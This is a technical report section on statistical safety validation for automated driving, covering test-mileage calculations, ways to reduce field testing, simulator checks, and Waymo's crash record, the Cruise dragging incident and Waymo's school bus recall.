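A hazard analysis can allow for unknown triggers by adding a category for everything else. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception software, divides driving into conditions that affect how often the software makes a given mistake, plus a "nominal" category for driving in which none of them applies. The categories do not overlap, and their total covers all the driving in question. The developer still has to measure the error rate in the nominal category, and a rare trigger there may not show up in the measurement.

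The data may also reveal triggering conditions missing from the model. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) attributes an excess of statistically unusual results in a type of scene to an unlisted triggering condition, which it then adds to the model. This method can only find conditions that have already affected the data.

The rate at which new triggers appear gives some idea of how many are still missing. The standard Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next event will have a new trigger is the share of events so far whose trigger has appeared only once. Suppose a test fleet makes 200 unwarranted stops in 2 million km, and engineers trace them to 25 triggers, 8 of which appeared once. Then about 8 in 200, or 4%, of future stops will have new triggers, which is one such stop every 250,000 km.

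To turn this into a risk, the developer has to assume how often those stops cause serious injury. If the rate is one in 1,000, as for the other stops, they use up 4% of the limit. If every one causes a serious injury, they reach 40 times the limit. The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles the test, so the developer can't use summer testing to predict how many new causes will appear in snow. Sorting causes more finely also raises the estimate, because more causes then appear only once in the same set of stops.

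Werling and colleagues rely on monitoring after release to deal with overlooked hazards. In their example, a team works around the clock to analyse every case in which a car in the fleet stops itself as a fallback. If such stops cluster on one stretch of road, the company switches the system off there. Monitoring can reduce the damage from a hazard missing from the calculation, but it can't show before release that the total risk is below the limit.

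### Finding the probabilities

Even for known hazards, someone has to estimate each factor in the sum. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023), a set of summer school slides, compares traffic data, test tracks and simulation as sources for these estimates. Tracks and simulators can show how often the car behaves hazardously once a triggering condition is present, and how often harm follows. They can't show how often the condition occurs on real roads, and they are poor sources for exposure. Traffic data are useful for exposure but can't show how a new system will respond to a trigger.

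A developer therefore has to combine several sources for one product. In the ice example, a test track could show how often the car fails to increase the gap, and recorded traffic could show how often vehicles occupy the next lane. It is harder to find out how often lorries carry loose ice. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) notes that triggering conditions need a new type of statistics, with defined units and boundaries, and that existing sources such as crash data, weather records and road maintenance reports would have to be read in a completely new way. Triggering conditions also depend on each other. For example, loose ice is more common in freezing weather, when the road may be slippery and the sensors dirty.

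Data from an earlier model does not solve the problem. Betschinske and colleagues found no established method for adjusting probabilities from an earlier system to a new one. For emergency braking, they describe replaying recordings from older vehicles through the new software. This tests the new software, but the developer still has to show that the old recordings lead to the same distribution of errors as new ones would.

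Putze tested no real system and ended with open questions, including whether anyone can assess risk numerically before deployment and how to deal with updates.

### From a tree of causes to test targets

The 2026 Qualcomm paper proposes a way to connect the hazard list to test targets. Analysts draw a tree with the harmful outcome at the top and work down through possible causes to the root causes. They then assign each root cause to a class of scenarios, which has its own targets for test coverage and confidence. If a target is not met, engineers can see which hazard it affects.

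The paper describes this mapping in a single paragraph. In the hands-off example, the tree leads from a collision down to a flaw in what the software has learned. The authors then assume, without measuring, that the residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, and derive requirements for the software that recognises where the car is. They call the example a proof of concept and did not test it on a real vehicle.

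The paper's figures also leave part of the conversion unexplained. One requirement allows the software to misjudge whether the car is inside its ODD once in ten hours, while the example overall target allows one undesired event, such as a collision, in a million kilometres. At 100 km/h, ten hours is 1,000 km, so to meet the target, at most one misjudgement in 1,000 may lead to such an event. The paper gives no evidence for that ratio. It does propose comparing the measured risk with the target and tightening the requirements if the risk is too high, which would be a sensible check if carried out.

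BMW's framework has the strongest evidence of practical use, since the company applied it to a system that customers use. However, Werling and colleagues warn that they chose their examples for clarity over realism, particularly in the numbers, so outsiders can see how BMW connected hazards to a limit but can't check whether the real figures were right. The system's hazard list is also probably much shorter than a robotaxi's, since it drives only in traffic jams, with a driver ready to take over.

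### When a rough calculation is good enough

Betschinske and colleagues know of Putze's objections and still rate the Annex C conversion as ready to use. They think a developer can manage the danger of overlooked dependencies by checking every assumption and documenting the evidence. The equation also ignores the uncertainty in each probability, but this concerns them less because many accepted benchmarks have no stated uncertainty either.

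That uncertainty can be large. If a developer observes 100 cases at each of the three steps and the bad outcome occurs in 10, its best estimate of the probability at each step is 0.1, but at 95% confidence the true value could be as high as about 0.16. Using 0.16 for all three makes the tolerable rate of unwarranted stops about four times lower. Betschinske and colleagues also consider the conversion independent of how the system is built. This is easier to accept for emergency braking, where a human chooses the route and speed, than for a driverless car that chooses both.

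The better defence is that even a flawed calculation makes people write down their assumptions. In BMW's example of the blocked lane, the first simulation predicted about 1,100 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, more than seven times the total for human drivers in the paper's invented statistics. The engineers found from the simulated runs that the car's initial speed mattered most and that more accurate control would have made little difference. They therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. They would probably have made the same decision even if the estimate had been wrong by a factor of three.

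Whether hazard analysis can support a release decision depends on how close the result is to the limit. Suppose the braking car has driven 240,000 km without an unwarranted stop, and the whole limit is allotted to unwarranted braking. The car would still pass if all three probabilities were doubled. If it had driven only 30,000 km, raising one of them from 0.1 to 0.11 would make it fail. In that case, the developer should measure the probabilities on its own cars, or drive further, before anyone relies on the result.

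## Whether enough evidence can be collected before release

When the limit concerns deaths, collecting enough evidence by driving more miles soon becomes impractical. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, an American policy research organisation, takes as its benchmark the US record for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. It calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than this benchmark.

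The 2016 RAND report "Driving to Safety" calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the US human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation treats every mile as a separate trial, which for events this rare gives almost exactly the same result as the Poisson rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009, less than half a percent of the required distance.

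The easiest version of the test assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths, because (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96, where 1.96 is the usual factor for 95% confidence. At human drivers' death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for a fleet of a hundred cars.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement over human drivers, but objects that RAND relied on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which RAND calculated without the Gaussian approximation. It also matters little at 5 billion miles, because a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would cause about 44 deaths over that distance, and RAND uses the approximation only when it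 expects more than 30.

A better objection, from the self-driving car website Driverless Future, is that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. The website is right, because the statistics assume independent events and one crash can kill several people. But the correction raises the required distance by only 6%, to 291 million miles.

### Miles driven by earlier software

Waymo's driverless cars have since covered the RAND distance of 275 million miles. They passed their first million miles in January 2023, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023), and Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million by the end of March 2026. Waymo's safety data page lists 271.3 million by the end of June, so the total probably reached 275 million in July. In October, the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, said the total was above 300 million, according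 to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

Waymo has not passed RAND's test with these miles. The test requires 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo counts deaths only within the wider category "serious injury or worse". RAND's benchmark is also an average for all vehicles and roads in the United States, which is the wrong comparison for taxis in five urban areas. The cars were already sharing the road with the public when they drove these miles, so the data could not have informed the decision to release them. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and judges readiness by its safety case.

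The fleet's software also changes over the several years it takes to accumulate the miles. A fleet could drive 275 million miles without a death, with the current version driving only the last 25 million. If the earlier versions had no risk of a fatal crash, the current one could kill an average of 12 people per 100 million miles, 11 times the human rate, and the fleet would still have a 5% chance of recording no deaths.

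Even the largest fleet would need most of a year to drive 275 million miles on a single software version. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates Waymo's driverless miles at about 6 million a week in late November 2026, so one version would need 46 weeks. At that pace, a company that replaced its software every six weeks would get 36 million miles from each version. A version exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 68% chance of covering that distance without a death.

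How relevant miles from an earlier release remain depends on what changed. A new passenger screen does not affect their relevance, but a retrained perception network may stop mistaking one sign for a vehicle and start mistaking another. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system's architecture or functions can shift its behaviour significantly. But a developer that discards all its miles after every update will never have much evidence about rare events. As a compromise, Waymo uses data from earlier releases that behave similarly enough. A developer can support a claim of similarity by running both versions on the same recorded drives, although this reveals only differences that appear in the recorded situations.

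### What a clean test costs a good system

A test that allows no events also fails many systems that meet the requirement. The car that brakes at misread signs had to drive 30,000 km without an unwarranted stop to show that it makes at most one in 10,000 km. If its true rate is a third of that limit, it will make one such stop in 30,000 km on average, and its chance of making none is e⁻¹, or 37%. It would therefore fail the test 63% of the time, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate would still fail 26% of the time.

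A developer can protect a good candidate by deciding at the start to allow some events and drive further. In each of these tests, a car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing:

| Events allowed | Distance | Three times safer: chance of failing | Ten times safer: chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 km | 63% | 26% |
| 1 | 47,400 km | 47% | 8% |
| 2 | 63,000 km | 35% | 3% |
| 4 | 91,500 km | 19% | 0.3% |

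If a test allows no events, a car has to be about 28 times safer than required to have a 90% chance of passing. A company confident of that margin can choose this test, which is the shortest. Others have to weigh the extra driving in a longer test against the risk of rejecting a good car and starting again.

Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet that drove 3.9 million miles without an injury, one of the shorter distances RAND calculated, would show that it injures people no more often than human drivers do. A developer can drive that far before release, but a fleet that injures people a third as often as human drivers would still have a 63% chance of injuring someone within that distance and failing the test.

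### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce field testing without giving up confidence in the result. For each, they asked whether the reduction can be calculated, what could make the result invalid, what is still missing before developers can use it, and how much testers need to know about the system's internals. They describe their ratings as subjective.

Two of the ten are the decompositions explained earlier, which set the test target for hazardous behaviour or its triggers instead of for injuries. Both can greatly shorten a test, but they depend on probabilities that may change with the system.

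Redundancy can also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the car brakes only if its camera and its radar both report an obstacle, and it may brake at no more than one confusing sign in 100. If the two sensors err independently, each may falsely report an obstacle at one sign in 10, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In the earlier calculation, the whole car had to pass 368 signs without braking. If the developer divides the same 2.5% chance of a wrong conclusion between the sensors, each has to pass only 42 signs without a false report.

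The saving disappears if the sensors make the same mistakes. If half of each sensor's errors have a shared cause, such as a large metal sign that both mistake for the back of a lorry, they will be wrong together at about 5 signs in 100, which is five times the limit. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this. Statistical models can allow for the dependence, but measuring its strength requires detailed knowledge of the design. Betschinske and colleagues add that developers can usually apply redundancy only to parts of a system, because a second independent channel for a whole function such as emergency braking is rarely affordable. Requiring both sensors to agree also creates a safety risk, because the car will not brake for a real obstacle if either sensor misses it.

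The simplest way to reduce the required test mileage is to accept a lower confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, which would cut their 275 million miles to 64 million. However, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time. The Darmstadt group found nobody who proposes lowering confidence to reduce testing and does not formally count this as a method, though the group rates it alongside the others. A smaller safety factor would also reduce the mileage. A developer who does either without a good justification could appear negligent.

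### Tests without a fixed length

In an ordinary distance test, a developer may not keep driving after an event in the hope of a better result. Sequential tests remove this restriction. As the car drives, the tester keeps comparing two possibilities: that its rate of unwarranted stops is r₀, the limit, or that it is r₁, a lower rate. Every clean kilometre favours r₁ and every stop favours r₀. Under a method that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, a car with k stops passes once it has driven

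d = [ln((1 − β) / α) + k × ln(r₀ / r₁)] / (r₀ − r₁)

where α is the chance of passing a car at the limit and β the chance of failing a car at the lower rate.

For the braking car, let r₀ be one stop in 10,000 km, r₁ a third of that, α 5% and β 20%. The car passes after 41,600 km with no stops, 58,100 km with one, or 74,500 km with two. It fails if the stops come too early, for example if the second comes within the first 9,600 km. A car with a true rate of r₁ would drive about 63,000 km on average before the test ended. The fixed-distance test that gives this car a similar chance of passing allows four stops and takes 91,500 km.

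The saving comes from not having to restart the test. Wald's test takes at least 41,600 km to pass, compared with 30,000 km for the ordinary test. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at an α of 1%, Wald's test can have a shorter minimum than the ordinary test only if the developer accepts a more than 92% chance of failing a car that has the lower rate.

To keep the chance of passing an unacceptable system at or below α, the developer must set both rates at least as strictly as the acceptance criterion. But Almasri, Fan and Mudunuri (2024) compared a barely acceptable rate with a worse one. Their test distances are shorter, but the Darmstadt group points out that a system slightly worse than the criterion allows could pass too often.

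### When the prior decides the verdict

Bayesian methods estimate the probability that the car's rate is within the limit, given the test results. The calculation needs a prior, which describes what the tester believes about the rate before the test. With a flat prior, every rate is equally plausible, and the required distance is 30,000 km, the same as in the ordinary test. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero, which reduces the required distance to 19,200 km.

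Suppose the braking car has driven 20,000 km without an unwarranted stop, and the developer will release it if the probability that it meets the limit is at least 95%. For a limit R and a distance d driven without an unwarranted stop, that probability is 1 − e^(−R × d) with the flat prior and erf(√(R × d)) with Jeffreys' prior, where erf is the error function. The developer might also want to use as evidence the 15,000 km that the previous software version drove without an unwarranted stop.

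| Prior | Probability that the car is within the limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 86.5% | Not enough evidence |
| Jeffreys' | 95.4% | Release |
| Flat, with the old version's distance counted in full | 97.0% | Release |
| Flat, with half of the old version's distance | 93.6% | Not enough evidence |

The car and its test record are the same in every row. A developer that wants to release the car could justify doing so with one respectable prior, and a sceptical reviewer could justify refusing with another. A car exactly at the limit would complete 20,000 km without a stop 14% of the time, almost three times the 5% that the ordinary test allows.

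ISO 21448 lets developers reduce test driving by using knowledge of similar systems, and a prior is a clear way to express that knowledge. But Betschinske and colleagues know of no standard method for turning it into numbers, such as how much of the distance driven by an old version should count. Until one exists, they recommend the flat prior. A developer that uses another prior should at least report the result under both, so that the decision-maker can see how much the result depends on the choice.

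### Harder routes and near misses

Testers can also drive more on the roads where trouble is most likely. Suppose roads with many confusing signs make up 1% of ordinary driving but half of the test. Unwarranted stops at those signs then occur 50 times as often, so the tester counts each as a fiftieth of a stop, the same kind of correction used in the Michigan team's simulated traffic. If all unwarranted stops happen on such roads, 600 km of this testing without one is as informative as 30,000 km of ordinary driving without one.

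That assumption may be wrong. If the stops have some other cause and occur equally often on all roads, a car exactly at the limit has a 94% chance of completing 600 km without one. Betschinske and colleagues see this confusion of correlation with cause as a serious threat to the method. Glauner, Blumenstock and Haueis proposed planning such routes in 2012, but the Darmstadt group found no attempt to calculate how much test distance this saves. The group calls the version with a statistical correction hypothetical. Real roads differ in layout, traffic, weather and light all at once, so finding out how each affects the system may require the field data the developer hoped to avoid collecting. The developer can safely leave out only the conditions in which the system is certain to be inactive.

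Extreme value analysis uses how close the car came to a rare event to estimate how often the event will happen, even if it never happened during testing. Suppose the software gives every harmless object a danger score and brakes when the score reaches 1. In 10,000 km, 400 objects score above 0.6, 40 above 0.7 and 4 above 0.8. If the number keeps falling tenfold with each step of 0.1, the score will reach 1 about once in 250,000 km. A distance test would need about 750,000 km without braking for a harmless object to support the same claim at 95% confidence.

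Extrapolating from near misses to the worst cases works only if both have the same kind of cause. For example, a picture of a car on the back of a lorry might score 1 when nothing else in the test scored above 0.8, so the engineers would have no warning of it in their data.

In studies from 2016 and 2017, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson used this method to estimate how often human drivers collide. Their estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than a distance test, but depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness to a collision. Betschinske and colleagues consider the method very promising and research on it particularly important, partly because engineers also learn from it how the system behaves. They note that nobody has set out clear criteria for choosing the measure. Outsiders can use the method only with a measure they can observe from outside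 the car, such as the car's distance from pedestrians.

### Replayed drives and simulated scenarios

Developers already replay recorded drives through new software, which can spare them a new road test after every change. They do not need that test if the recordings come from the final set of sensors and engineers have validated the replay.

Recordings usually can't be reused after a change of hardware, because a sensor with a different resolution or mounting position records the same road differently. Even the vehicle's vibration can affect the measurements. In 2021, the supplier ZF announced a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded. Betschinske and colleagues found no details of how it works and no scientific method for checking whether such converted data are good enough. Recordings also go out of date as traffic changes.

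When a developer tests new software on recorded traffic, the other vehicles cannot react to what it does. If the new version wrongly brakes for a sign, the lorry behind it drives on as it did in the original recording. The developer can see the mistake in the replay, but has to simulate the lorry driver's response to find out whether anyone would have been hurt.

Scenario testing leaves out uneventful driving. In a method from de Gelder and colleagues (2021), analysts estimate how often each scenario in the ODD occurs per hour of driving, simulate the system's response and add up the expected number of undesired events. This approach could greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, but the Darmstadt group considers it unproven in practice because the published examples are limited in complexity and scope.

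The method relies on a complete list of scenarios and on the assumption that results between two tested cases resemble those cases. For example, it assumes that a car that avoids a van cutting in at 15 m and at 20 m will also avoid one at 17 m. Autoware's fault at the small roundabout showed that this assumption can fail. Testing more closely spaced cases would find more of these faults but would require more runs.

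Researchers can calculate the chance that their driving data have missed a type of scenario. For instance, a type that occurs once in 10,000 km on average has a 5% chance of not appearing in 30,000 km. But Betschinske and colleagues found no agreed threshold for how complete the collection of scenarios has to be. They expect scenario testing to still depend partly on field testing, because developers need data from real roads to check their coverage.

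The group concludes that all ten methods have substantial gaps and that none can fully replace field testing. A developer could combine several, for example by replaying recordings of difficult routes and estimating triggers and responses separately. The reductions in field testing might multiply, but the result would be valid only if the assumptions behind every method used held.

### Checking a simulator against the road

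Road tests before release often depend on simulation too. A trained driver usually sits behind the wheel and takes over when a crash seems likely, so engineers have to work out what the car would have done without the intervention. If their simulator underestimates the risk of a crash, they will record some would-be crashes as harmless.

Engineers can check a simulator by performing the same manoeuvre in it and on a test track, then comparing when the software detects the obstacle, how hard the car brakes and where it stops. The difference they can accept depends on the decision the simulation informs. If the simulated car stops half a metre shorter than the real one, the error hardly matters when the simulated car stops 3 m from a pedestrian, but when it stops only 30 cm away, the real car would hit the pedestrian.

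Betschinske and colleagues judge current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles too imprecise for a fully virtual test, because small errors can grow as they pass between parts of the simulation. Test tracks have much simpler surroundings than real streets, and testers can't reproduce the weather or easily coordinate many vehicles. A simulator that matches track results may therefore still be wrong about more complex conditions, such as a wet junction full of cyclists.

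Comparing a simulator's total crash rate with that of real traffic can also mislead. The Michigan team's simulated drivers crashed about as often as real ones only because the team had tuned them to do so. A fairer check would use data that played no part in the tuning. Even then, a simulator could match the total while producing too many rear-end collisions and too few junction collisions. It would then give the wrong result for a system that is good at avoiding one type and bad at avoiding the other.

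Checking a predicted injury rate directly takes too much driving, which is the problem RAND identified. If a simulator predicts one serious injury in 10 million km, engineers would have to observe 96 injuries, over about a billion kilometres, to confirm the prediction to within 20%. Unwarranted stops are easier to check. If the simulator predicts one in 10,000 km, a million kilometres of real driving is enough for the same precision. The developer can separately check how often vehicles follow closely and how quickly their drivers react. These checks show which parts of the injury prediction rest on observation, but they do not prove that the prediction is right.

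### How much driving a level 3 system needs

The 2024 draft of ISO/TS 5083, ISO's specification for automated driving, suggested a more practical test distance for level 3 systems, about as much real-world driving as for current level 2 systems. Betschinske and colleagues, who quote this passage, point out that calculating the distance for a higher level in the same way as for level 2 would give an unfeasible target. The final specification, whose British edition is BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025), appeared in May 2025 and superseded the draft, so developers can no longer rely on the draft's wording alone.

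Equal test distances for level 2 and level 3 systems are hard to justify by calculation. Suppose the driver of a level 2 car prevents harm in 99 of every 100 dangerous system errors. At level 3, the driver may be reading, and if nobody corrects those errors, the same number will cause 100 times as much harm. To stay within the same injury limit, the level 3 system can make only a hundredth as many dangerous errors, so a 30,000 km test would have to be extended to 3 million km.

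Some level 3 systems can make up part of that factor because, in a slow traffic jam, collisions injure fewer people and a request to take over may come early enough for the person to respond. The developer has to make up the rest with other evidence, or start with a few cars and accept that some evidence will come from driving among the public.

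## Whether release decisions have held up on public roads

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles on public roads for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. The comparison pools many software versions, each of which the company's safety board approved. It can therefore show whether the board's release decisions worked out well overall, but not whether any single decision was right.

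### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's newest peer-reviewed comparison, which Kusano and colleagues published in 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), it found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The company's safety data page applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June 2026. Phoenix accounts for 92 million of those miles, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million, Los Angeles for 67 million, Austin for 21 million and Atlanta for 9 million. Waymo reports these rates per million miles:

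| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals follow from Waymo's crash counts, which are about 183, 80 and 3, if the human benchmark is exact.

Waymo bases the human benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%.

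How far Waymo's injury rate falls below that of human drivers depends on the city. Waymo's rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rate is much higher in San Francisco.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars match careful drivers. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers cover, which makes their crash rate hard to calculate. Insurance data do allow a comparison with newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with modern driver assistance.

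Among the main types of injury crash, rear-end collisions had the smallest reduction relative to human drivers. Waymo had 88, and human drivers would have had 169 over the same distance. That is a reduction of 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Injuries from unwarranted braking would fall into this category. But the published totals do not separate crashes in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle from those in which it was hit, and Waymo does not assign fault, so it is unclear from these figures whether braking is to blame.

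The data show very little about fatal crashes. Waymo does not report them separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles without a death that RAND calculated would be needed, and a single death, whoever caused it, would make that distance insufficient. Only three of Waymo's crashes caused a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. That count may rise because Waymo marks cases as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

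### Independent checks and missing mileage

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

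Companies must report far more minor crashes than ordinary drivers do, so the researchers had to judge which ones a person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes across all operators, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars. If they had kept twice as many Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 37%.

IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Its result for all police-reportable crashes varied much more between cities. The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's advantage therefore seems more certain for injury crashes than for crashes in general.

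Critics have also questioned the mileage, because an empty car has no occupants who could be injured. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Since crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as injury crashes, empty cars probably explain only a small part of the improvement. A separate injury rate for trips with passengers would still help people decide whether to ride.

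Hardly any of this analysis is possible for other companies. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company, but could not calculate crash rates because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS concludes that the federal reporting system is not good enough for continuously monitoring a large expansion. Cruise published its own comparison in 2023, in which its first million driverless miles produced fewer than half as many collisions as human driving in similar conditions, but its service was suspended within months.

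### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's permits.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, told NHTSA in a recall report that November, covering 950 vehicles, that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to move the car out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that a camera had picked up the woman's legs but the software failed to track her. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

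Pulling over was itself a safety measure, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. Cruise had evidently considered what its cars should do after a crash and had given them different responses to different impacts. The public documents do not make clear whether its hazard analysis included a person trapped under the car. The acceptance criterion for this case, if there was one, is also unclear, so it is impossible to tell whether Cruise set a weak target or had none.

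In its recall report, Cruise estimated that, without a software change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have had only a 5% to 39% chance of having such a crash in 5 million miles, roughly the distance Cruise had driven without a human driver by then. More road testing would probably have missed the fault too. A track test with a dummy under the car could have revealed it in an afternoon, but only if someone had thought of the scenario.

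Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay put after a crash like this one, and took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. The company's handling of the crash hurt it as much as the crash did. The California regulator accused Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to show officials the full video over a poor connection but had not told them what happened after the first stop. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

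### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights turn off. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on too early.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, traces the fault to a release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, so a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off. Neither the feature nor the new prediction method was dangerous alone, and no part had failed, which makes the fault an example of a functional insufficiency.

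Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. The media also reported an incident in Atlanta that day, possibly the same one, in which a car drove around the front of a bus near students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its investigators noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and judged that earlier incidents were likely.

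Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in these events. On 30 October a company committee approved an urgent fix, and the whole fleet had it by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

In a letter to Waymo, the Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still in the road (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that software updates were in place, though some of those cars may not have received the fix yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would agree to this.

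Waymo refused the request because it believed that the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It had the means to comply, since it told a California regulator the following month, in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), that it may restrict its service at certain times of day. On 2 December the Safety Board reviewed the problem, along with figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

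### Violations after the fix

The district also lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. A school official quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) said two or three more violations followed. The same article reported that the Austin total had reached 24 by mid-January.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles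 also passed the bus.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's fix for school bus violations had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026) and has reached no finding. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer and not every violation leads to a citation.

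This hazard was well known, unlike that of a person trapped under the car. Waymo had designed its cars to stop for school buses, and compliance with road rules is one of its twelve release criteria. But the company has not published which rules it treats as most important, the minimum scores it requires or the August release's results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests left out the kind of encounter in which the two functions conflicted, or included it with a pass mark low enough for the release to meet.

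Waymo called the validation of the fix successful in its recall report, and it may well have been for the original fault. But a test of the driving software alone would not have exposed a remote worker's wrong answer, so a validation target for this hazard has to cover the whole service, including its remote workers.

### How a good average hides a repeated violation

In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a Waymo spokesperson responded to the complaints partly by citing an average of twelve times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than the human benchmark. That average can be accurate even if Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, as the complaints say.

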